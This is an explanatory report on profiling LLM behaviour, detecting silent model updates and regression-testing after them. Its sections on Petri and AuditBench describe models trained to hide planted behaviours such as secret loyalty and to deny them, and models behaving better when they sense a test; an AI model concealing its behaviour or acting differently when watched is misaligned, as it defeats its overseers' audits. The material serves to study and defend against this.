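These scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Many of the seeds don't try to provoke the behaviour a given score measures, so a deception score of 0.2 doesn't mean that the model deceives one user in five. The comparison is reliable only if the seeds stay the same. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote many of the old seeds and added 70 new ones, and some target models then took less unprompted initiative, apparently because the new versions made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious and the models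 missed them. A company that upgrades Petri between two profiles would have to audit the old model again.

A monitoring agent also cannot calculate D from a Petri audit in the ordinary way, because the auditor adapts its questions to the target's answers, so the two versions never receive the same x. The agent has to compare average scores instead, and the auditor's variability adds to the noise.

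Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, to compare each new model's behaviour across a range of simulated scenarios. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. An add-on for version 3.0 can run the audit with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software, so it can reveal faults that arise in that software. Models can often tell that they are being tested and may behave better as a result, although the realism measures in Petri 2.0 roughly halved the rate at which Claude models showed this awareness.

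### How often auditing agents find what is there

Nobody knows how many faults an audit of an ordinary model has missed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AuditBench* by planting the faults themselves. They trained each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and secret loyalty to a country, into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. For each behaviour, they trained two versions on example conversations and two on documents that described it. They then trained all 56 models not to admit to the behaviour.

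The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a classifier judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
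| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many passages of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the target to write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Overt behaviours such as flattery were easy to find because they turned up in ordinary replies, but behaviours with a narrow trigger were much harder. One model gave gushing feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator often missed this in ordinary chat because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When the investigator had the target model write user messages, some began with a claim to work at Anthropic, which the investigator could then try.

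Petri did poorly when Sheshadri and colleagues tested it, but they used its first version with the default seeds, which are largely about sabotage and don't match the planted behaviours well. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone. It found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the transcripts, against 60 with chat alone. Since the two methods helped with different faults, a company could reasonably run both.

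The best tool's success rate varied widely with the training method. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. The investigator also sometimes failed despite having good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often used a productive tool only five to ten times before returning to chat, and sometimes saw the hidden behaviour without recognising it as the answer.

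These success rates are too generous for judging a monitoring agent in one respect, because AuditBench's headline score doesn't penalise wrong guesses. Ten guesses can include at most a few correct ones, and a retailer whose agent reported ten suspected faults after every update would soon stop reading the reports. The test is also too hard in another respect, because the investigator had no earlier version of the model for comparison, and a monitoring agent often will. Newer investigators than Haiku 4.5 may also do better.

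### Profiles from working records

A company can also build a profile from records of its agents' work, without asking any test questions. Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code sessions was an example. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this on a much larger scale in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, starting with 345,667 published records of agents doing tasks such as programming, research and customer dialogue. After filtering and sampling, they analysed 27,803 records from 80 models in 50 harnesses.

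They measured 318 features of each record. Some described actions, such as how often the agent made a plan after checking a result, and others described language, such as how often it wrote "we". Since the task and the harness affect these features too, they fitted a model of the form

feature = average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + noise

and removed the estimated task and harness effects. They then discarded any feature that failed one of three checks. 179 features were stable when the same model did the same kind of task, 118 of those also held up across tasks, and 79 of those differed reliably between models.

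A factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together, reduced the 79 features to six traits: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful, stating what they would do next at almost every step, and GPT-5.1 was among the least. The labels should not all be taken literally, since "responsible" describes a model that writes "we", "please" and "thanks", whether or not it acts responsibly.

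Newer models were more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and much less "responsible" (−0.68). Planfulness was the only trait associated with greater success at the tasks. A questionnaire would not have given the same profile, because the models' descriptions of their own personalities had little to do with their behaviour. Self-reported extraversion, for instance, had a correlation of 0.07 with the energetic trait.

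These profiles separate models on average, but little can be inferred from a single record. Zhao and colleagues kept a feature if at least 10% of its remaining variation lay between models, so up to 90% could lie between runs of the same model. They compared models with different names, mostly on public benchmarks, and did not test whether the method would detect an update to a deployed model. A monitoring agent should not copy their correction for the harness without thought, because it makes sense for comparing models but would remove the kind of change that made Claude Code worse.

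## How an agent notices that a model has been changed

Measuring a full behaviour profile takes hundreds or thousands of model calls, so a monitoring agent needs a way to tell with fewer calls when the old profile may be out of date. The retailer can record every edit it makes to its own assistant, but if the provider updates the model without announcing it, the retailer has to infer the change from the model's outputs.

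### Changes to the operator's own configuration

To detect a configuration change, the monitoring agent can compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software called KYA ("Know Your Agents"), which writes the fields that define an AI agent in a standard format and hashes the result. These fields include the agent's system prompt, model name, tools and access level. Quadri counts 18 fields, but the paper lists 19. KYA leaves out counters and timestamps, which change whenever the agent runs.

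At each check, KYA compares the current hash with the approved one. If they differ, it looks up the approved version, lists the fields that changed, logs the difference and asks a person to review it. If somebody at the retailer adds a line to the system prompt, the next check will list the system prompt as a changed field.

A hash covers only the fields on the list. KYA's list has no field for reasoning effort or caching, which caused two of the three Claude Code faults. The third, a new line in the system prompt, would have changed the hash. A changed hash also doesn't show whether someone corrected a typo or deleted a refund rule.

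Quadri names three changes that hashing can't detect: the provider puts a new model behind the same name, a tool starts to return different data, or the documents in the retrieval index change. The retailer could detect many of the document changes by hashing the documents as well. A new model is harder to detect because nothing changes on the retailer's side.

### A silent update as a hypothesis test

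Providers change models and servers for many reasons, such as to block a new way around the safety rules or to save money with quantisation (storing the model's weights at lower precision). Some changes are accidents. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) treats change detection as a hypothesis test of whether a model's parameters at a later check, θ₁, differ from its parameters when monitoring started, θ₀.

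H₀: θ₀ = θ₁ (the model has not changed)

H₁: θ₀ ≠ θ₁ (the model has changed)

The test can raise a false alarm when H₀ is true or miss a change when H₁ is true. The customer can't see the parameters θ, so any practical test has to compare outputs. An alarm doesn't prove that the parameters changed, because a hidden system prompt or a different chip can also shift the outputs.

An agent can check for changes by repeating a benchmark, much as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did with ChatGPT, but doing so continuously is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

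### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually the top five to 20, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes. They send the prompt "x", request one token of output with its log probabilities, and repeat. The numbers fluctuate even if the model hasn't changed, because servers process requests in batches and spread them over different chips. The method therefore compares averages:

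S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens in the results, āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the earlier sample, and b̄ᵢ is its average in the later one. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and another's from −1.2 to −1.1, S = (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15.

The method uses a permutation test to find out whether 0.15 is unusual. It pools all the readings, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one. If only three splits in 1,000 do, chance is a poor explanation for the 0.15.

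### How small a change it can detect

To test the method on known changes, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered copies of an open model. It fine-tunes some copies on between one and 512 real conversations, deletes a fraction of the weights in others, and adds random noise to the rest. Applying it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters gave 290 copies. The researchers then compared each original with itself 1,000 times and each altered copy with its original 1,000 times.

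The AUC measures how well each method separates altered copies from originals. It is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen comparison of an original with an altered copy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen comparison of an original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

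| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices. The first two intervals overlap, so the saving in cost is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. However, log-probability tracking has a large advantage on some small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 with one weight in 1,024 deleted. To reach the same AUC, the algebra questions needed about one weight in 16 deleted, and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a popular, inexpensive kind of fine-tuning that changes the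 weights much less.

The $0.14 also pays for only about one request an hour. At that rate, a test that compares ten readings from before an update with ten from after it needs about ten hours of readings after the update, so a customer who wants an answer within an hour has to pay more.

An agent with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms. If it tested an unchanged model every hour at the usual 5% significance level, it would raise about 440 false alarms a year. A live monitor needs a much stricter threshold, so it will miss some of the small changes that count toward its benchmark score.

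### Changes on live services

Chauvin and colleagues sampled 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. An endpoint is one model served by one provider. They compared each set of 24 readings with the next 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at Fireworks and zero at OpenAI, although the strict threshold may have missed changes at OpenAI. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each host can alter what it serves, even though customers might expect open-weight models to be especially stable.

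No provider confirmed any of the changes, so the numbers of false alarms and missed changes are unknown. Chauvin and colleagues contacted several providers about the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Many customers can't use the method because it needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. Providers can also block the method unintentionally. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out the method's one-token requests. A dishonest provider could hide a change by recognising the prompt "x" and continuing to send it to the old model.

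### Prompts on which two answers are tied

If the API returns only text, the agent can look for prompts where the two most probable first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most probable token, so most prompts give the same first token every time. But when two tokens are almost tied, rounding and server noise can change which one the model outputs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues call such prompts border inputs. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same first token every time.

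Their theory explains why ties are so useful. For a small change to the parameters in direction h, the strength of the evidence is

SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀ Jᵀ Σ J h

where τ is the temperature, J describes how strongly the model's raw token scores respond to its parameters, and Σ describes the spread of the output distribution. As τ approaches zero, 1/τ² grows without limit. If one token is clearly ahead, Σ shrinks even faster and the evidence disappears. If two are tied, Σ stays above zero, so for almost any direction of change the evidence grows without limit.

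The method, called B3IT, works as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produce more than one first token.
2. Send each of the five 50 times to establish a reference.
3. At each check, send each of the five three times and compare the mix of tokens with the reference.

The simplest rule would raise an alarm whenever a token appears in one set of samples but not in the other. With k equally likely tokens, n₁ reference samples and n₂ new ones, the false-alarm probability for one prompt is at most

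k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

Suppose a prompt has two tied tokens, and B3IT compares three new samples with 50 reference samples. If the model is unchanged, the three new samples will still all be the same token about 25% of the time, making the tie look broken, so one prompt is not enough. With five prompts, all five ties would look broken only about once in 1,000 checks, if the prompts are independent. In practice, B3IT averages the differences over the five prompts.

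On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative, a temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches a public record that the host Together AI began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model on January 29, 2026. An agent could have found that change by reading the host's changelog, without any statistics.

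In a separate search, the researchers found no border input for 22% of 131 endpoints. The search excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so it is weak evidence about flagship models. Models that reason before they answer can also be a problem, since the provider may hide the first token or charge for the reasoning.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

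*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a text-only test for customers who buy access through a reseller and suspect that it is supplying a cheaper model. The test asks about obscure facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Most models know common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. The test therefore uses questions between these extremes, which one model answers consistently but other models often answer differently. A consistent answer can help identify the model even if it is wrong.

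The auditor asks the genuine model to propose such facts, keeps those that it answers consistently under different settings, and asks them all again to measure how often it disagrees with itself. From that rate the auditor calculates a cautious upper limit, p₀, which the true rate should exceed only 1% of the time. If k of n answers from the suspect service differ from the stored ones, the auditor calculates

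p = Pr(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

and reports a different model if p is below 0.05. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, disagreed with itself on 4.3% of 681 questions. That gives a p₀ of about 6%, so the test raises an alarm once about 8% of the answers differ. Like the retailer's null-rate calculation, this assumes that the questions are independent.

Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 models. The method detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price tier or a cheaper one, with no false alarms in 16 tests of unchanged models. It detected only 72 of 85 substitutions by a model from a more expensive tier, because a stronger model can reproduce many of the weaker one's correct answers. This limits its use for detecting silent updates, since a provider's new version is often an improvement. All 13 misses occurred with sets of at most 115 questions, so a larger set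 might help.

The method is also designed to tolerate small changes. It flagged none of nine alternative hosts, though several served quantised versions. A more sensitive test on individual answers did distinguish some of the hosts from the original. The method still works with different system prompts and through coding agents such as Claude Code, so the retailer could send the questions through its own harness.

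Fang and colleagues built the method to catch resellers, but it also found changes over time. After seven weeks, all 16 models still matched their original answers. On day 179, the researchers retested 11 of them. Ten still matched, but GLM-5's disagreement rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, far more than chance would explain.

| Method | What the agent needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
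| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from the API | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Most endpoints don't supply them |
| B3IT | The first token of each reply | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Some models have no known border inputs |
| KBF | Short answers to factual questions | Up to $0.67 per audit in September 2026 | Can miss upgrades and small changes |

The first two costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices, while the $0.67 is for GPT-6 Astra. A company could reasonably run one of the inexpensive tests every hour and KBF every few weeks, or whenever it suspects it is getting a different model.

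### What providers disclose

Customers would need these tests less if providers announced every change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examined public documents and standard API access at nine model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and at seven companies that host models. It scored the providers on 29 questions about topics such as versions, changelogs and safety evaluations. The average score was 44%. OpenAI got 23 points out of 37, and Meta got eight.

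All nine providers offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name pointed to. Such a list matters because the model behind a general name can change many times. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months, through ten documented releases. Eight providers kept release notes, but these covered launches and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models.

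Seven providers published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one evaluated. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version in its evaluation, but customers still have to trust that the API serves that version. The hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, which shows that better evidence is technically possible.

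Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure:

- If a change shifts the model's capabilities or refusals beyond a set threshold, or adds a dangerous capability, the provider must evaluate the model again in full.
- If behaviour on a large set of prompts drifts beyond a threshold, the provider must update its documentation.
- If the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a safety classifier or the computing budget for each answer, it must disclose the change within a fixed period.

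The third rule is probably the easiest to enforce, because it doesn't require measuring an effect. The first two need thresholds, and the paper gives only illustrative ones. Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for good-faith benchmarking, since six of the nine providers have terms that prohibit or could discourage it.

Only one author did the scoring, though the other checked the evidence for it. The study measures what providers publish, so it can't show how often they make silent updates.

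### Whether the change matters

The size of an alarm is a poor guide to the importance of the change that caused it. Log-probability tracking flagged a change at the host Chutes in which the tokens were different but the probabilities were the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, which converts text to tokens and back. Customers may have noticed nothing. Conversely, a provider could make its model stop sooner during busy periods, which would shorten every answer without affecting the first token, so a monitor that checks only the first token would miss it.

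Even a real change of model may be harmless to a particular customer. A retailer can't infer from a shift in what the model writes after "x" whether its assistant still asks for an order number before issuing a refund. The monitoring agent has to rerun the refund tests to find out.

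## What is tested again after an update

Once a monitoring agent has noticed an update, the work of re-profiling falls into seven steps:

1. Hold the new version back, or limit what it can do and how many customers it serves.
2. Mark the old behaviour profile as invalid, so that no alarm depends on it.
3. Run the tests on the new version.
4. Compare the results with the old profile and with fixed requirements.
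5. Decide whether to accept the version, adjust the software around it or go back.
6. Store the new results as the reference.
7. Resume monitoring.

None of the sources discussed here covers the whole sequence. Work on bank model risk covers steps 2 and 6 best, and work on software engineering covers most of the others.

### Holding the new version back

If the retailer can choose when to switch models, it can keep the old one running while it tests the new one. Alibaba does this with the software that runs its language models, according to *RTP-LLM* (2026). A new version that passes the regression tests, which check that existing functions still work, enters a limited production rollout. Alibaba then compares the new version's error rates, abnormal outputs, speed and resource use with those of the version in service. If the new version does worse, the rollout pauses, and this can trigger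 a return to the old version.

The retailer could also run the new version in "shadow", where it receives copies of real requests but customers see only the old version's replies. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which uses robots and similar agents as its case study, found that shadow running exposed faults that isolated tests had missed. On average, each experimental run revealed 8 extra cases of unstable retries and 17 of drift from policy. Shadow running works less well for long conversations, because the customer's later messages respond to the old version's replies.

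A limited rollout doesn't have this problem, but its results depend on when it runs. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that traffic may shift during the comparison. A trial in the week after Christmas would mostly show how the two versions handle refunds. Running both at once makes the comparison fair for that week, but the result may not hold in March.

If the provider replaces the model without notice, the retailer cannot test the new model before it goes into use. The retailer can still limit the damage, for example by sending all refund requests to a person until the tests are finished.

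### Why the old profile cannot stay in force

After an update, the old profile describes a model that no longer serves customers. If the monitoring agent keeps using that profile, harmless changes in style may set off alarms every week. A real fault may also go unnoticed because it falls within limits that suited the old model.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a strict rule for this situation in banks. Their monitor uses an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning. It converts the agent's written reasoning from a set of approved runs and averages the vectors into a reference, g, which they call the Golden Path. It then averages the vectors from the most recent live runs, p, and calculates

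D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

D is zero when the two averages point in the same direction, and the monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold calculated from the approved runs. A new model may make the same decisions but word its reasoning differently, which would shift p and make both g and the threshold useless.

When a new model version appears, the rule requires the bank to do four things:

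1. Suspend the agent immediately.
2. Invalidate the Golden Path and clear the store of recent live runs.
3. Put the agent through its full validation tests again, and use the results to build a new Golden Path and threshold.
4. Reinstate the agent only if it passes.

The size of the third step depends on the agent's risk score:

R = 0.6 · (I × A) + 0.4 · T

Here I is the harm a wrong output could do (1 to 10), A is the agent's autonomy (1 to 5), and T is a weighted count of its tools, capped at 20. Suppose the retailer rates its assistant at I = 6 and A = 4, meaning staff see only the exceptions. Read access to the order database adds 0.5 to T and an irreversible refund tool adds 5, so R = 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 16.6. That puts the assistant in Tier 2 (15.2 to 28.5), so it would need at least 200 new samples of reasoning, with at least 20 reviewed by a person. A Tier 1 agent needs at least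 500 samples, with at least 50 reviewed by a person. The rule allows no waiver for either tier.

Suspension is safe but disruptive, because customers lose the assistant until it passes. If the same model runs all of a company's agents, one release could stop them all on the same day. A company that can stay on the old version would do better to keep it running while validating the new one, but the rule doesn't provide for this. The validation tests also compare the new version with fixed benchmarks instead of its predecessor, so a version could pass and still be worse than the one it replaces. The retailer should therefore stop using the old profile for alarms but keep the file, since the comparison in step 4 requires the old results.

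The rule also depends on the bank finding out about the new version. Narayanan and Nagaraj's system polls the provider's API for the version number hourly for Tier 1 agents, daily for Tier 2 and weekly for Tier 3. A Tier 2 agent could therefore run on an unvalidated model for up to a day. Polling can't detect a model change that leaves the version number the same, so the bank would also need a change detector that tests the model's outputs. The rule is untested, since the paper's simulation covers other parts of the framework.

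The system suspends an agent if its system prompt no longer matches the registered hash. Changing the embedding model invalidates every Golden Path, even though the agents themselves are unchanged.

### Testing actions instead of promises

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of regression tests that covers the main workflows and every important failure seen so far. The tests run automatically after a change to the model version, the prompt templates or the ranking of search results, and after any major update to the documents. They check for breaches, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and allow the wording of answers to change.

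The test set must stay the same between versions. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, stores a hash of the test set to ensure this. In a pilot with four successive versions of a classifier, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

It is tempting to test an agent by asking it what it would do. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, show why this doesn't work. They gave three open-weight models (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) the same persona, the same memories of resisting pressure and the same rules. The test had 96 items from 12 regulated domains. Each run had three stages:

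1. The researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. They gave it a multiple-choice scenario in which only some options followed the rules.
3. They challenged its decision and recorded its final choice.

They repeated every item five times under four conditions, for 3 × 96 × 5 × 4 = 5,760 runs. A judge model rated each stated commitment from 1 to 5 and checked each choice against the permitted ones. The table shows the results with the standard persona and memories.

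| Model | Runs with a commitment of 4 or 5 | Followed the rules after pressure | Same, without the persona and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 100% | 93.8% | about 94% |
| Gemma | 100% | 97.1% | about 91% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 94.5% | about 93% |

Every model promised to comply in every run, so the promises didn't help predict which model would break the rules more often. Switching between GLM and Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 percentage points, and between Gemma and DeepSeek by 2.5. GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points, about as much as Kang and colleagues found between two runs of the same model.

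The last column shows that the persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. A retailer that has refined a system prompt for one model therefore can't assume that it will work on the next. Kang and colleagues also told the agent that its infrastructure had changed and that it should hold to its principles, but this made no significant difference.

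The differences between models are less certain than they might seem from the number of runs, because the 96 items are variations on only 12 scenarios and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The 95% interval for the 2.5-point difference starts at 0.1, so chance could explain it. The study also swapped models from different families, and two versions of the same model may differ less. But the finding that the promises didn't predict anything doesn't depend on these small differences. The retailer should have a simulated customer demand a refund without an order number, then check whether the assistant called the refund tool.

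### How an average hides a regression

Suppose the retailer runs its 500 probes on both versions of the assistant and gets these results:

| Kind of request | Probes | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery and order status | 200 | 180 (90%) | 192 (96%) |
| Product questions | 150 | 129 (86%) | 141 (94%) |
| Ordinary refunds | 100 | 92 (92%) | 93 (93%) |
| Attempts to refund somebody else's order | 50 | 50 (100%) | 41 (82%) |
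| All | 500 | 451 (90.2%) | 467 (93.4%) |

The new version mishandles nine of the 50 attempts to refund a stranger's order, up from none with the old version. The average score rose by more than three points, so someone who saw only that score would favor the update.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

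NFR = Pr(new version wrong | old version right)

The retailer's flip rate is at least 9/451, or 2%. It may be much higher, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the category totals. To calculate the exact rate, the monitoring agent needs the old result for each probe.

*RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) measured negative flips in retrieval when BM25, a long-established keyword search method, was replaced with newer neural methods. On 3,452 questions about Wikipedia, BM25 returned a relevant passage in the first ten results for 1,600, and the neural method E5 did so for 2,959. However, E5 failed on 63 of the questions where BM25 had succeeded. On 648 financial questions, another neural method fixed 184 and broke 28, which was 9% of those that had worked with BM25. Even a small change to one of BM25's settings broke at least 20 of the 1,600 Wikipedia questions.

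Irankhah and Arif found that merging the old and new rankings reduced E5's losses from 63 to 12 but also reduced the net gain from 1,359 questions to 997. A retailer might accept the smaller gain for questions about its returns policy, where a newly wrong answer does more harm than a missed improvement.

Predicting which cases will flip and testing only those would save money. Sheng and Lu tried this on updates to small open models, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. The best signal varied with the task and the update. On one set of multiple-choice questions, confidence had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old model was known to have answered correctly, but only about 0.6 on the full set, not far above chance. Many of the signals require access to the model's internals, which a customer of a closed model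 doesn't have.

### Compatibility gates

A category score is useful only if somebody has decided in advance what score is acceptable. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose in *Test Before You Deploy* that the company using a model write a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for its own application. The company then groups its tests into risk categories and runs each test several times. A compatibility gate compares each category's score with the contract, and a single failure blocks the update and starts a review.

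Their example is an assistant that writes code. It must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, format its structured output correctly every time and produce no security violations. With similar requirements, the retailer would reject the new version in the table because of the nine bad refunds, despite its higher average.

The thresholds are hard to set because both the test sample and the model's answers vary. Suppose the gate requires at least 95 correct answers out of 100 independent probes. An assistant that is right 97% of the time will fail about 8% of its tests, and one that is right 93% of the time will pass about 29%. Requiring zero violations can also let a faulty assistant pass. An assistant that mishandles 2% of attempts to refund a stranger's order would get through 50 such probes without a mistake about 36% of the time, but through 200 less than 2% of the time. The retailer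 should therefore devote most of its testing budget to the categories where it can tolerate the fewest errors.

Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. In their small trial, they gave 25 prompts by hand to seven Claude models, three to five times each. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable from model to model, while structured output varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that the provider may have changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness is at least as likely.

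A gate can block an update only if the company controls when the update takes effect. If the provider has already replaced the model, a failed gate only alerts the company, which then has to adapt its prompts or switch to a fallback.

### Deciding whether to go back

Rolling back an update can cause regressions of its own. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 caused a 6.7% regression, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. The loss from moving back matters more if the retailer's customers already rely on the new version.

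A company could also keep both versions and send only the riskiest requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests. Doing so repaired some negative flips but also lost some of the new model's correct answers. Only one of three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, 1.8 points on 164 programming problems.

### Storing the new reference

If the retailer accepts the new version, its results become the baseline for future monitoring. The monitoring agent will then treat any fault that the tests missed as normal. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore require a new baseline to cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases and attacks, and to contain enough samples that don't vary too widely. Human reviewers must also label at least 10% of the samples as acceptable reasoning.

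These conditions don't protect against a slow decline over many updates. If the retailer tolerates a loss of one point per update and always compares with the previous version, the score could fall ten points in ten updates without failing a comparison. Fixed requirements in a production contract prevent this, as does an occasional comparison with a much older profile.

Before monitoring resumes, the agent should discard any window that mixes replies from both versions, and recalculate its null rate and alarm thresholds. It also has to renew the references for its change detectors, because a prompt on which the old model's two most likely tokens were tied will probably not produce a tie in the new model.

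### Testing the system that customers receive

Even after all this work, the retailer can miss a fault if it tests something different from what its customers use. Anthropic's April 23, 2026 account of the Claude Code complaints shows how easily that happens. The three changes reached users for different reasons.

| Change to Claude Code | Why Anthropic's checks didn't stop it |
|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and Anthropic accepted the trade |
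| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour |
| A cap on the length of replies | The evaluations were too narrow |

In the first case, the tests detected a small loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. It tried to make the effort setting more visible, but most users stayed on the default.

The second change got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, and it hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it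 had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each one's effect, and found that the third change, a cap, had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It did so in combination with other changes to the prompt, so a test of that line in isolation might have missed the drop.

Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It has also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. These measures address the second and third failures better than the first, which was a matter of judgement.

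The tested product may also differ from the one in use in other ways. InfoQ reports complaints from users that Claude Code hands some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expect, and that only detailed logs show it. Anthropic's account doesn't address this. A behaviour profile should in any case record which models did the work.

Faults can also arise below the harness, in the servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that made Claude worse in August and September 2025 although the models' weights were unchanged. One bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The programmer Simon Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice from Anthropic that says the problem with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 on August 28. Anthropic ended it by rolling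 back an update to its inference stack, the software that runs the models.

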